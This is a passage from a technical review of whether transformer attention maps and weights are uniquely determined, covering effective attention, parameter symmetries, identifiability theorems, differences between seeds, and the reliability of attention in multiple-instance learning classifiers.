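The large peak on the separator in the middle layers disappeared from the average effective attention, as did a peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. The example may explain why. The first token's value is 0, so its effective weight is 0 however large its raw weight was. Similarly, if the separator's value vector is close to zero compared with those of other tokens, a head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the output. According to Sun and Marasović, the analysis by vector length also found that the separator contributes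 little. This supports Clark and colleagues' explanation, because a head's weights must add up to one even when it has nothing to add to the output.

Removing the null-space part may also uncover links that were hard to see. Brunner and colleagues examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. The raw weights were mostly on the special tokens and neighbouring words. In the effective attention, the largest weight away from the diagonal linked "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. The object of "make" was another "them", which referred to the same children. Brunner and colleagues warned against generalising from this one passage.

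Sun and Marasović ran a larger test with BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. They used a classifier trained on 400 hand-labelled maps to sort 1,000 maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes typically appear when many tokens attend to the same special token. On a task that asks whether one text follows from another, 43.1% of the raw maps had such stripes, alone or with a diagonal, but only 14.3% of the effective maps did. Block patterns, which show attention within each sentence, appeared in 4.5% of the raw maps and 32.6% of the effective maps. The differences were much smaller on single sentences from film reviews.

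The separator and punctuation generally lost weight in this test, but CLS did not. In Brunner and colleagues' example, the weight of CLS vanished, and the analysis by vector length also found that CLS contributed little, so the methods disagree about this token.

The size of these changes is puzzling. In MRPC, one of the five tasks, the model judges whether two sentences have the same meaning, and the pairs in Brunner and colleagues' sample averaged 58 tokens. For any pair of up to 64 tokens, raw and effective attention should be identical. Yet in Sun and Marasović's results for MRPC, the share of maps with vertical stripes fell from 46.7% to 16.6%. They set the maximum length to 128 tokens and may have padded shorter texts with empty tokens to reach it. If so, the null space would include directions that move weight to the empty tokens, which BERT's mask does not allow. The pattern classifier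 was also trained only on raw maps, and may be less reliable on maps with negative weights.

### Which maps can a head produce?

The proof considers only how a head uses its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. The score matrix is a product of queries and keys, so its rank is at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, which is also usually 64.

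The score behind an attention weight $A_{ij}$ is $\log A_{ij} + c_i$. The constant $c_i$ can differ between rows, because adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. A head can produce a given map only if some choice of these constants gives a score matrix of rank $d_k$ or less. Depending on the map, the lowest rank that any choice gives can be as high as 127 for 128 tokens.

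Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative attention maps that met all the conditions of the original proof. All of them needed a score matrix of full rank, which is above the limit of 64, so the head couldn't have produced any of them. This is a gap in the proof if we count only maps that the head can compute. But it doesn't show that the original map is unique, because low-rank matrices are so rare that a random search would almost certainly miss them.

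In fact, a count of the adjustable numbers suggests that producible alternatives do exist. For 128 tokens, the queries and keys contain 2 × 128 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Of these, 4,160 are redundant: 4,096 because one can transform all the queries and undo this in the keys, and 64 because adding the same vector to every key does not change the map. That leaves 12,224 ways to vary the map. Keeping the output fixed imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 conditions, so about 4,000 degrees of freedom should remain. Without the limit on rank there would be about 8,000. The objection therefore removes roughly half of the freedom at this length. With only 16 entries per key, there would be 3,824 adjustable numbers, fewer than the conditions, and the map might well be unique. (Such a count can fail for special inputs, but it is a better guide than random sampling.)

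Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two remedies, shorter keys and longer value vectors. In a standard transformer, the head dimension is the length of a token's vector divided by the number of heads, and the heads' outputs are joined end to end. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead gave every head value vectors with 512 entries and added the outputs. The null space then had dimension zero for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. The dimension rose above zero before inputs reached 512 tokens, probably because long texts contain words with similar meanings, whose vectors are more likely to be combinations of one another.

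Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one-layer versions of both designs on ten text classification tasks. With 64 entries per key, the changed design was more accurate on all ten, for example 87.7% against 80.3% on IMDB reviews. Its longer value vectors gave it more parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Shorter keys did not reduce accuracy. The standard design reached 88.4% on IMDB with keys of a single number, though they suspect that harder tasks would need longer keys.

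These results show that one can build a classifier whose head outputs uniquely determine its attention maps without losing accuracy on such tasks. In practice, the maps may still be only loosely determined. Bhardwaj and colleagues count a direction as part of the null space only if its effect is below about 0.006% of the largest effect of any direction. A map can therefore count as identifiable even if some changes to it barely alter the output.

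### Weights that sum to one

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted a unique version of the map that remains a probability distribution. They argue that a mixture with negative weights is hard to interpret. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the map that lies in the smaller null space from step 3, whose vectors also sum to zero. Each row still gives the same output and sums to one.

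In the three-token example, this means removing the component along (1, −2, 1). Both maps become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which in this case is a probability distribution and gives an output of 1.

The weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that they can't. With the same three values, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which sum to one and give the correct output, 0.15. The proof goes from $n$ tokens to $n+1$ by setting the last weight aside and treating the rest as a case with $n$ tokens. But the remaining weights no longer need to sum to one, so the assumption for $n$ tokens does not apply to them.

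Efficient attention is unique given the head's output, but a prediction contains much less information than that output. Two maps can therefore have different efficient attention and still lead to the same prediction. This matters for the 2019 dispute because Jain and Wallace kept only the prediction nearly fixed, not the attention unit's output vector.

Naim and Asher's experiments used the older classifiers from that dispute, not transformers. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention changed the predictions very little, as it should. They also replaced every weight $a$ with $1-a$, which changed the predictions noticeably, and they present this as evidence that different efficient attention leads to different predictions. But in a review of 179 words, the new weights add up to 178 instead of 1. We would expect this to change the predictions, so the result tells us little about other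 valid attention maps.

### From one input to retrained copies

All of these results concern a single trained model and a single input. The theorem holds $T$ fixed and changes only $A$, but retraining BERT from another seed also changes the value vectors and the head's output. The theorem therefore allows for attention maps that differ between seeds but does not show that they do.

The seed could affect an attention map through the map's null space. For a given input, a small change to the map within this null space does not affect the error, so training on that input does not correct the change. The null-space part of the map then depends on the initial weights and on how training on other inputs has changed the query and key matrices, which all inputs share.

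For the same reason, other inputs can rule out alternatives. Suppose that a head always gives the three positions the same weights. The maps (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) are equivalent for the values 0, 1 and 2, but for the values 0, 1 and 0 they give outputs of 0.6 and 0.2. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove a much more general result for networks that consist only of attention layers. For almost all such networks, the outputs of every layer on a finite set of well-chosen inputs determine what the layers do on all other inputs. (Whether they also determine the weights is a separate matter.)

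No published study appears to have compared retrained copies of BERT by their effective attention. The closest work is *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, in which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared the token vectors and raw attention weights of 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds. For each layer, they trained an invertible network to convert one copy's vectors into another's, and measured the remaining distance. For token vectors, this distance was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 in the later ones. For attention weights, it was only 0.0002 to 0.0004, and fine-tuning hardly changed this.

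Ren and colleagues conclude that tokens interact in very similar ways in all the copies. The small distances they report are weaker evidence than they look, because attention weights are themselves small. In a passage of 128 tokens, the average weight is less than 0.008, so even a large relative difference can give a small distance. They also compared the maps after a flexible conversion trained to make the copies agree, so two maps that match in this comparison may look quite different to someone who reads them directly.

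Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT from two random initialisations for each of four sentiment tasks and compared the importance that each copy gave to the words, without using a learned conversion. One of their methods traces importance back through the layers using only attention weights. Its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 across the two copies, the lowest correlation of four methods on every task.

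Agreement was generally lower on the two tasks with long reviews than on the two with short texts. A growing null space could explain at most part of this pattern, because methods that use gradients instead of attention weights showed it too. The attention scores were also poor explanations, since deleting the words they ranked highest reduced accuracy little more than deleting random words. Their fairly high agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence of their value.

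Effective attention can differ between two copies of BERT even if they have identical attention maps and compute the same function. This is because BERT adds a learned constant to every value vector. Attention weights sum to one, so this constant passes unchanged to the output, where another learned constant could do the same job. If both copies have weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), but the values are 0, 1 and 2 in one and 1, 2 and 3 in the other, the effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) in the first and about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) in the second. Naim and Asher's version is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in both, so it is better for comparing copies, even though its weights can be negative. But copies whose values differ by more than a constant generally have different null spaces, so even this version could differ between heads that attend to exactly the same tokens.

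## The weight matrices behind an attention map

An attention map changes with every input, but the query, key, value and output matrices that produce it stay fixed once training ends. Comparing these matrices between retrained copies avoids comparing maps text by text, but many different sets of matrices produce exactly the same maps and outputs. Two copies can therefore have very different weights even if they compute the same function.

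### Changes that leave a head as it was

The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Take any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size, and replace $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$. The new score is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top M^\top (M^{-1})^\top W_K x_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j,$$

because $M^\top (M^{-1})^\top = (M^{-1}M)^\top$ is the identity matrix. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If $M$ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is 9 − 4 = 5. The second entries contributed 2 to the score before the change and −4 after it, so their individual contributions have no fixed meaning.

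The same argument applies to values and outputs. A head multiplies its weighted average of the token vectors by $W_O W_V$, so replacing $W_V$ by $N W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O N^{-1}$ doesn't change the head's output. The order of the heads doesn't matter either, because the layer adds their outputs. The 12 heads in one layer of BERT have about 479 million possible orders.

Adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so some parameters have no effect on the attention map, as Morrow points out. For example, if a model adds a learned constant vector $b$ to every key, each score in row $i$ changes by the same amount, $q_i \cdot b$. Two copies of the model could therefore have entirely different key constants and identical maps.

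Morrow calculates that the freedom to choose $M$ accounts for about $1/(2H)$ of the parameters with $H$ heads, which is half for a single head and about 4% for BERT's 12. The small percentage is a little misleading, because changing $M$ can alter every entry of both matrices.

### Why training does not remove the freedom

In the toy problem with $ab = 6$, training nearly preserved $a^2 - b^2$. For a head without constants, the corresponding quantity is the matrix $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$, which does not change if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) derives the complete set of such conserved quantities for layers with several heads.

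Not every symmetry has a conserved quantity of its own. For example, a small linear network with four independent symmetries has only three conserved quantities. The remaining symmetry rotates both matrices together. An ordinary penalty on large weights can't determine this rotation either, because rotating a matrix doesn't change the overall size of its weights.

Practical optimisers combine the current gradient with momentum from earlier steps, so they don't follow the gradient exactly. In Morrow's small experiments, the optimisers' updates could move the weights partly in directions that had no effect on the model. The final query and key matrices therefore depend on the random start and on details of the optimiser that are irrelevant to what the head does.

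A head's weight matrices can change without changing what the head computes, so comparing the query or key matrices of two copies entry by entry does not show whether their heads work differently. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) identifies the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ as the parts of a head that such changes do not alter. Elhage and colleagues describe heads by the same products.

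Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, measured how much of the difference between trained weights comes from symmetries. They took six-layer networks for images and text, reset the first attention layer, and retrained only that layer from different seeds. Networks whose weights were weighted averages of two such copies had higher error than the copies themselves. Putting the heads in matching order left 62 to 91% of this increase in error. Aligning the matrices inside each head as well left only about 7 to 12%, so most of the increase came from differences in weights that don't affect the layer's output. When they retrained whole networks, however, the method succeeded only on small datasets. On larger ones, either the copies really differ or the alignment missed something.

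### The products need common coordinates

One thing that such an alignment has to deal with is the coordinates of the token vectors. Suppose that in one copy token "a" has the vector (1, 0), token "b" has (0, 1), and a head has the query-key product

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then "a" gives "b" a score of 3. Another copy might use the same vectors turned by 90 degrees, so that "a" is (0, 1) and "b" is (−1, 0). To give the same score, its product must be

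$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two heads do the same thing, but their only non-zero entries differ in position and sign. Tran and colleagues note that a transformer can rotate all its token vectors in this way without changing its function. This holds exactly if the model normalises vectors only by their length (RMSNorm). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, which complicates the symmetry.

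In the first layer, one can easily avoid the problem by comparing each head's scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary instead of comparing the products, because the scores don't depend on the coordinates. In later layers, one has to find the rotation between the copies first.

Tran and colleagues also subtract the mean of each row of the query-key product before they compare heads. This is safe if the entries of every token vector have the same sum, as they do after LayerNorm without learned scaling. The subtraction then changes all the scores in a row by the same amount.

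Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The score at distance $n$ then depends on $W_Q^\top R_n W_K$, where $R_n$ is the rotation for that distance. The matrix $M$ must be compatible with every rotation, which reduces its free parameters from 4,096 to 64 per head when queries have 64 entries. But a head no longer has a single query-key product to compare, because there is a different matrix for each distance. In grouped-query attention, another common design, several heads share their keys and values, so they must also share $M$.

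### What one layer's function determines

Many pairs of query and key matrices can give the same product. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, prove how far the function a layer computes determines the products themselves. They consider a layer that receives a sequence of vectors and returns one number at the last position. Each head then amounts to a query-key product $P_h$ and a vector $v_h$, which converts a token vector into its contribution to the output.

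Kim and Kim reduce such a layer to a canonical form. They merge all heads with the same $P_h$ by adding their vectors $v_h$, and drop a merged head if its sum is zero. Two layers give the same output for all sequences of three vectors if and only if they have the same canonical form, apart from the order of the heads.

The merging is necessary because heads with the same product have the same attention map for every input, so the output depends only on the sum of their $v_h$. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) used this case to show that a multi-head layer, unlike a single-head one, can compute the same function with many sets of parameters. For example, if the two heads with a combined effect of 0.6 have the same map, splitting the effect into 0.6 and 0 or into 0.3 and 0.3 gives the same output.

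Heads with different products, however, cannot cancel each other. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proved a version of this result, and Kim and Kim's method gives a simple explanation. If a sequence has one special token followed by $m$ copies of another, and a head's score for the special token is higher by $s$, then the special token gets a weight of $r/(m+r)$, where $r = e^s$. The head adds a term $c\,r/(m+r)$ to the output, where $c$ is the difference between the contributions of the two kinds of token. If two heads have $r = 1$ and $r = 2$, their terms cancel at $m = 1$ only if $c_1 = -\tfrac43 c_2$, and at $m = 2$ only if $c_1 = -\tfrac32 c_2$. They cancel at both values of $m$ only if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are zero.

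Tran and colleagues prove a similar theorem for layers with RoPE. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only by the symmetries described above. The theorem requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads score tokens in the same way at every distance. Randomly chosen weights satisfy these conditions with probability one.

Trained weights probably also satisfy these conditions strictly, but may come close to violating them. Two nearly identical heads are very hard to distinguish using the outputs. Kim and Kim construct a pair for which there is no general limit on how much a small error in the outputs can distort the recovered heads.

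A more serious problem is that Kim and Kim assume one can feed the layer any vectors and read its exact output. The first layer of a language model receives only vectors from a fixed vocabulary, and later layers receive only what earlier layers produce. Training covers even fewer of the possible inputs, because ordinary text hardly ever contains one word followed by many copies of another. Two models trained from different seeds can therefore give the same outputs on all realistic text but different outputs on the inputs that the theorem needs.

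### Deep networks

The softmax makes it easier to determine the weights from the function. Without it, doubling all the scores and halving all the values would leave the output unchanged. In a conference talk, *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention* (2026), Henry described how normalisation breaks such symmetries. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn conjectured in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2025) that normalisation makes even deep attention networks identifiable, apart from exceptional cases. They proved this for a single layer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) still called the deep case an open problem.

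Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, then proved the conjecture for a large class of normalisations that includes softmax. ("Normalised" here means that the attention weights add up to one, and is unrelated to LayerNorm.) The function determines the product of all the value matrices and each layer's query-key product in the coordinates of the original input. In the second layer, for example, it fixes $V_1^\top W_Q^\top W_K V_1$, where $V_1$ is the first layer's value matrix. It doesn't fix $W_Q^\top W_K$ on its own, since the second layer could undo a rotation of the first layer's output.

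The proof recovers the layers one at a time:

1. If all the input vectors are equal, averaging them has no effect. The output then reveals the product of the value matrices.
2. Next, take two vectors that differ slightly, $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$. Leaving the value matrices aside, the first layer moves their mean by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which depends on its query-key product.
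3. The same layer shrinks the difference between the two vectors to the order of $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer therefore moves the mean by only about $\varepsilon^6$, and the third by about $\varepsilon^{18}$.
4. Because these effects have different sizes, one can work out the first layer, subtract its effect exactly, and go on to the next.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the three effects are on the order of $10^{-2}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-18}$. The last is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, which has about 16 digits. In one of Konda's tests, a three-layer network with 96 weights had 52 directions in which changing the weights affected the output. Ordinary arithmetic detected only 40 of them, missing the 12 weakest, which belonged to the last layer. In another test, on a smaller network, output noise with a standard deviation of about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ made the average error in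 estimating a last-layer weight larger than the weight itself.

The theorem also has exceptions. If a layer's query-key product is zero, the layer gives every token the same weight, so all its output vectors are equal. The query-key products in later layers can then take any value without changing the model's output.

Konda's theorem doesn't cover GPT-style models. It assumes one head per layer and no mask, feed-forward layers or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Skip connections can prevent token vectors from becoming too similar, so the loss of sensitivity may be less severe in practice, but Konda leaves trained networks to future work. The result by Sarangi and colleagues allows several heads per layer but leaves out feed-forward layers and LayerNorm. According to Tran and colleagues, no one has yet fully described the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

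### Blurred heads with the same predictions

If a model receives only a restricted set of inputs, heads with quite different maps can give the same predictions. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, give an example in which the next token depends on the previous two. The model has to compute $A_1 x_{t-1} + A_2 x_{t-2}$, where the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ turn each token into scores for the possible next tokens. Two heads can do this in a sparse way or in a blurred way:

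| Solution | Head | Weight on $x_{t-1}$ | Weight on $x_{t-2}$ | Value matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | 1 | 0 | $A_1$ |
| Sparse | 2 | 0 | 1 | $A_2$ |
| Blurred | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | $2A_1 - A_2$ |
| Blurred | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | $-A_1 + 2A_2$ |

In the blurred solution, the total effect of $x_{t-1}$ is $\tfrac23(2A_1 - A_2) + \tfrac13(-A_1 + 2A_2) = A_1$, and the total effect of $x_{t-2}$ is likewise $A_2$. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ were the numbers 5 and 2, the blurred heads would have the values 8 and −1. Someone looking only at the second head would conclude that it lowers the score, mainly in response to $x_{t-2}$, although both tokens raise the score.

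There are infinitely many such solutions. Write the sparse attention weights as the rows of a matrix and multiply it from the left by

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1-a \\ b & 1-b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le a, b \le 1,\quad a \ne b.$$

Each row of $S$ sums to one, so the new weights are still valid attention weights. Because $S$ is invertible, combining the value matrices using $S^{-1}$ gives the same output. The example uses $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$. Similar constructions work for more heads.

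This does not contradict Kim and Kim's theorem, because the attention weights in the example depend only on position, and the position codes never change. If the vectors that determine the scores could vary freely, the sparse and the blurred heads would respond differently, and one could tell from the output which of them the layer contained.

Training still found the sparse solution consistently. Yüksel and colleagues trained small transformers with three heads on sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12, which were divided into three groups of different importance. At first, all three heads attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group while the other two adjusted their value matrices to compensate, and later another head moved to the third. The same sequence occurred with different optimisers, initial scales and amounts of data.

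A simplified version of the model helps explain this. After the first group, the equations allow a family of resting points at which the second head divides its attention between the first two groups, and all of them give the same predictions. Yüksel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting point, the second head moves all its attention to the second group rather than stopping at a mixture. Mixtures also tend to need larger value matrices, which may be another reason training from small weights avoids them.

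The blurred heads fit the data equally well, so the copies' agreement comes from the optimiser and the initial weights, as in the toy problem. The total effect of each position, however, is the same in all the solutions. Multiplying each head's weight on $x_{t-1}$ by its value matrix and adding up the results gives $A_1$, the effect of $x_{t-1}$ on the prediction, whether the heads are sparse or blurred.

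If the groups of positions overlap, there may still be several sparse solutions, and the seed can influence which one training finds by setting the initial weights. If all the attention matrices start at exactly zero, the heads remain identical and learn only the first pattern. Smaller datasets lead to fewer stages. With 600 training sequences, the model gave very little weight to the third group, so a missing entry in a learned matrix may only mean there was too little data to learn a weak effect.

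### Large weights that do not help

Even a matrix that the symmetries cannot change may be a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and multiplied its matrices together to find the direct effect of each part on every other. One resulting table shows how much each input token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Its rows and columns stand for actual tokens, so it does not depend on the choice of internal coordinates.

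This table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, but its information has to pass through vectors with only 256 entries, so the model can't set every entry of the table independently. Suppose three tokens should each affect only themselves, but the model has only two dimensions for them. If it represents them by three vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart, each token affects itself with strength 1 but also affects the other two with strength −0.5. Turner and colleagues call such by-products interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

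The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". In the table, however, the largest weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this weight, but any effect it has makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the output and whether removing it increases the prediction error. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Ranking weights by their effect on the output worked much better than ranking them by size, and the weights with the very largest effects were all helpful in their sample. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects increased the error by only about 0.01, compared with a total of roughly 3.3. The query-key products showed the same general pattern.

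Large weights can be helpful or misleading. For a unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights helpfully pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. For a unit that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from token positions. These looked important, but a second set of weights that reached the unit through attention almost cancelled their variation.

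Turner and colleagues did not compare different seeds. Interference weights might well vary more between copies than helpful ones, because training does little to correct a weight that hardly affects the output. If so, keeping only the entries that agree across several copies would remove some interference weights, but not those that arise in the same way in every copy, for instance because similar tokens always end up with similar vectors.

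## Classifiers of sets with a known answer

Comparing copies of a model shows which parts of a learned matrix are stable, but checking whether those parts are right requires a known answer. Film reviews don't come with a reliable list of the words that matter. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) therefore built datasets in which they knew the important items, trained 4,500 classifiers on them, and checked the attention maps against those items.

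### Bags of instances

Their classifiers do multiple-instance learning. The input is a bag, which is an unordered set of items called instances, and the training data has only one label for each bag. In the basic task, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. If $y_m$ is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, the label is $Y = \min(1, \sum_m y_m)$. Cancer diagnosis often has this form. A laboratory cuts a microscope image of tissue into many patches, of which only a few may show a tumour, and the only label is the patient's diagnosis. If an attention map highlighted those patches, doctors would learn where the tumour is, even though nobody had marked it in the data.

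Haab and colleagues added two variants with three populations of instances. In the AND task, a bag is positive if it contains both population 1 and population 2. In the XOR task, it is positive if it contains exactly one of them. Population 0 is irrelevant background in both tasks. The AND task imitates a tumour in which two communities of cells support each other's growth. The XOR task imitates one in which they weaken each other, for example by making the tumour respond better to drugs.

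They used three kinds of data for each task:

- **Gaussian vectors.** Each instance is four random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The means are (0, 0, 0, 0) for the background, (1, 1, 1, 1) for population 1 and (−1, 1, 1, 1) for population 2.
- **Handwritten digits.** Images of a 3 form population 1, images of a 9 form population 2, and all other digits are background. In the basic task, 9 is background too.
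- **Single-cell measurements.** Each instance is a real cell from a breast tumour, described by the amounts of 27 proteins. Two types of basal cell, which indicate more dangerous tumours, form populations 1 and 2, and luminal cells are the background.

Every bag has 250 instances. The network turns each instance into a vector, computes a score from it, and converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax. A second network then classifies the weighted average of the vectors. As in the LSTM classifiers, the attention map has only one row.

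Haab and colleagues scored maps by the area under the curve (AUC), which they computed only for positive bags. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important instance has a larger weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. For example, if two important instances have weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and two unimportant ones have 0.3 and 0.1, the important instance has the larger weight in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

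A perfect score is impossible for the Gaussian vectors because the two populations overlap. In the basic task their means are a distance of 2 apart, so the best possible ranking has an AUC of about 0.92.

### Accurate classifiers with poor maps

For each of the nine combinations of task and data, Haab and colleagues tried many configurations of layer sizes, depth and learning rate. They kept the five with the best validation accuracy (accuracy on bags held out to choose between models) and trained each from 100 random seeds. Choosing models this way imitates a researcher who doesn't know which instances are important and can choose only by accuracy.

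Some configurations gave reasonable maps almost every time, with AUCs close to 0.75 in one Gaussian example. In others, a substantial share of copies had AUCs near 0.5. In the table, a configuration is unreliable if at least 10% of its copies had an AUC below 0.65. The last column shows the largest difference, across configurations, between the best and worst maps among a configuration's most accurate 10% of copies.

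| Data | Task | Mean AUC | Unreliable configurations | Largest AUC difference among accurate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Basic | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.28 |
| Digits | Basic | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 0.42 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.83 |
| Cells | Basic | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0.62 |
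| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.81 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |

On the basic Gaussian task, every copy had a validation accuracy of 100%, so filtering by accuracy could not remove the bad maps. On the digits and cells, the rank correlation between accuracy and map quality was between −0.03 and 0.12. The correlation was higher on the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks, at 0.50 and 0.65, but even there the most accurate copies differed in map quality.

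Some of the maps were worse than random. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a difference of 0.83 on the XOR digits means that at least one highly accurate copy had an AUC of 0.17 or less. That copy gave most of the important digits smaller weights than the background.

The basic Gaussian task shows how a network can be so accurate with a poor attention map. If the network gives all 250 instances the same weight, the average vector is close to (0, 0, 0, 0) for a negative bag and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for a positive one, in which about half of the instances are positive. Each of these numbers has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a classifier can easily tell the bags apart. Since equal weights are good enough, correcting the attention map would do little to reduce the training error. Haab and colleagues found that their bad models gave nearly uniform attention to much of the data, apart from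 a small minority of instances that were not always positive.

The correct answer is less clear for AND and XOR. Haab and colleagues chose to call populations 1 and 2 important in both tasks, but a bag of digits can be positive in the XOR task partly because it contains no 9, and attention weights can't show the effect of a missing digit. In the AND task, a map that consistently ranks population 1 above the background and population 2 below it has an AUC of about 0.5, the same as a random map. Some maps with low scores on AND may therefore contain information about one population.

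A recent test on brain scans found a similar gap between accuracy and map quality. Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, treated each scan as a bag of slices and trained networks to detect bleeding. Their dataset of 21,744 scans also has a label for each slice, which they did not use in training. The type of attention that Haab and colleagues used classified scans with an AUC of 0.919, practically the same as weighting all slices equally (0.920). Its attention weights identified the slices with bleeding with an AUC of 0.736 (standard deviation 0.052 across three divisions of the data). A fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, which does not depend on the image, reached 0.850.

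This makes a score of about 0.75 less impressive, at least when an item's position is informative. The items in Haab and colleagues' bags are in random order, so no such shortcut exists there.

### Averaging twenty maps

Since most copies had reasonable maps, Haab and colleagues tried ensembling. For each bag, they averaged the attention weights of 20 trained networks, and the averaged weights still add up to one. The networks were either copies of one configuration or came from several configurations. The table shows the percentage of maps with an AUC of 0.65 or less.

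| Data | Task | Single network | 20 copies, one configuration | 20 networks, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Basic | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian | AND | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 42.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits | Basic | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits | AND | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Digits | XOR | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells | Basic | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells | AND | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
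| Cells | XOR | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ensembling removed the poor maps in most cases, but not on the AND tasks with Gaussian vectors and digits. On the basic Gaussian task, combining copies of the same configuration made no difference on average across five configurations, though Haab and colleagues report that ensembling failed badly for some configurations. If all the poor ensembles on this task came from the one unreliable configuration, about a quarter of its ensembles were poor.

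The 0% figures for ensembles are also uncertain, because each is based on 150 ensembles. Even if these were independent, finding no poor map among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. They were probably not independent, because ensembles built from the same pool of trained networks share members.

Haab and colleagues suspect that ensembling failed where the networks differed on which instances were important, and suggest a majority vote instead of an average. A vote could help because averaging gives more influence to networks with sharply concentrated attention, whether or not they are right. Suppose that two networks each give three instances the weights (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), and a third gives them (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The average is about (0.26, 0.24, 0.50), which ranks the third instance first, although two of the three networks rank it last. A majority vote would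 pick the first instance.

The same effect may explain the successes. A bad network with nearly uniform attention adds almost the same amount to every instance, so the better networks determine the ranking. But voting can't help if most networks make the same mistake, and on Gaussian AND, 69.3% of the single maps were poor.

Another option is to change the training, as *CAR-MIL* (2026) does by adding a term based on counterfactual attention. It measures an instance's importance by the difference between its actual and counterfactual scores. On bags of handwritten digits with known answers, these differences matched the important instances substantially better than ordinary attention did.

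### Random scatter and shared error

Suppose that the correct importance of an item is $t$ and that copy $s$ gives it the value $t + b + e_s$. Here $b$ is an error that all copies share, and $e_s$ is random scatter with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the scatter is independent between copies, the average of $M$ copies has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

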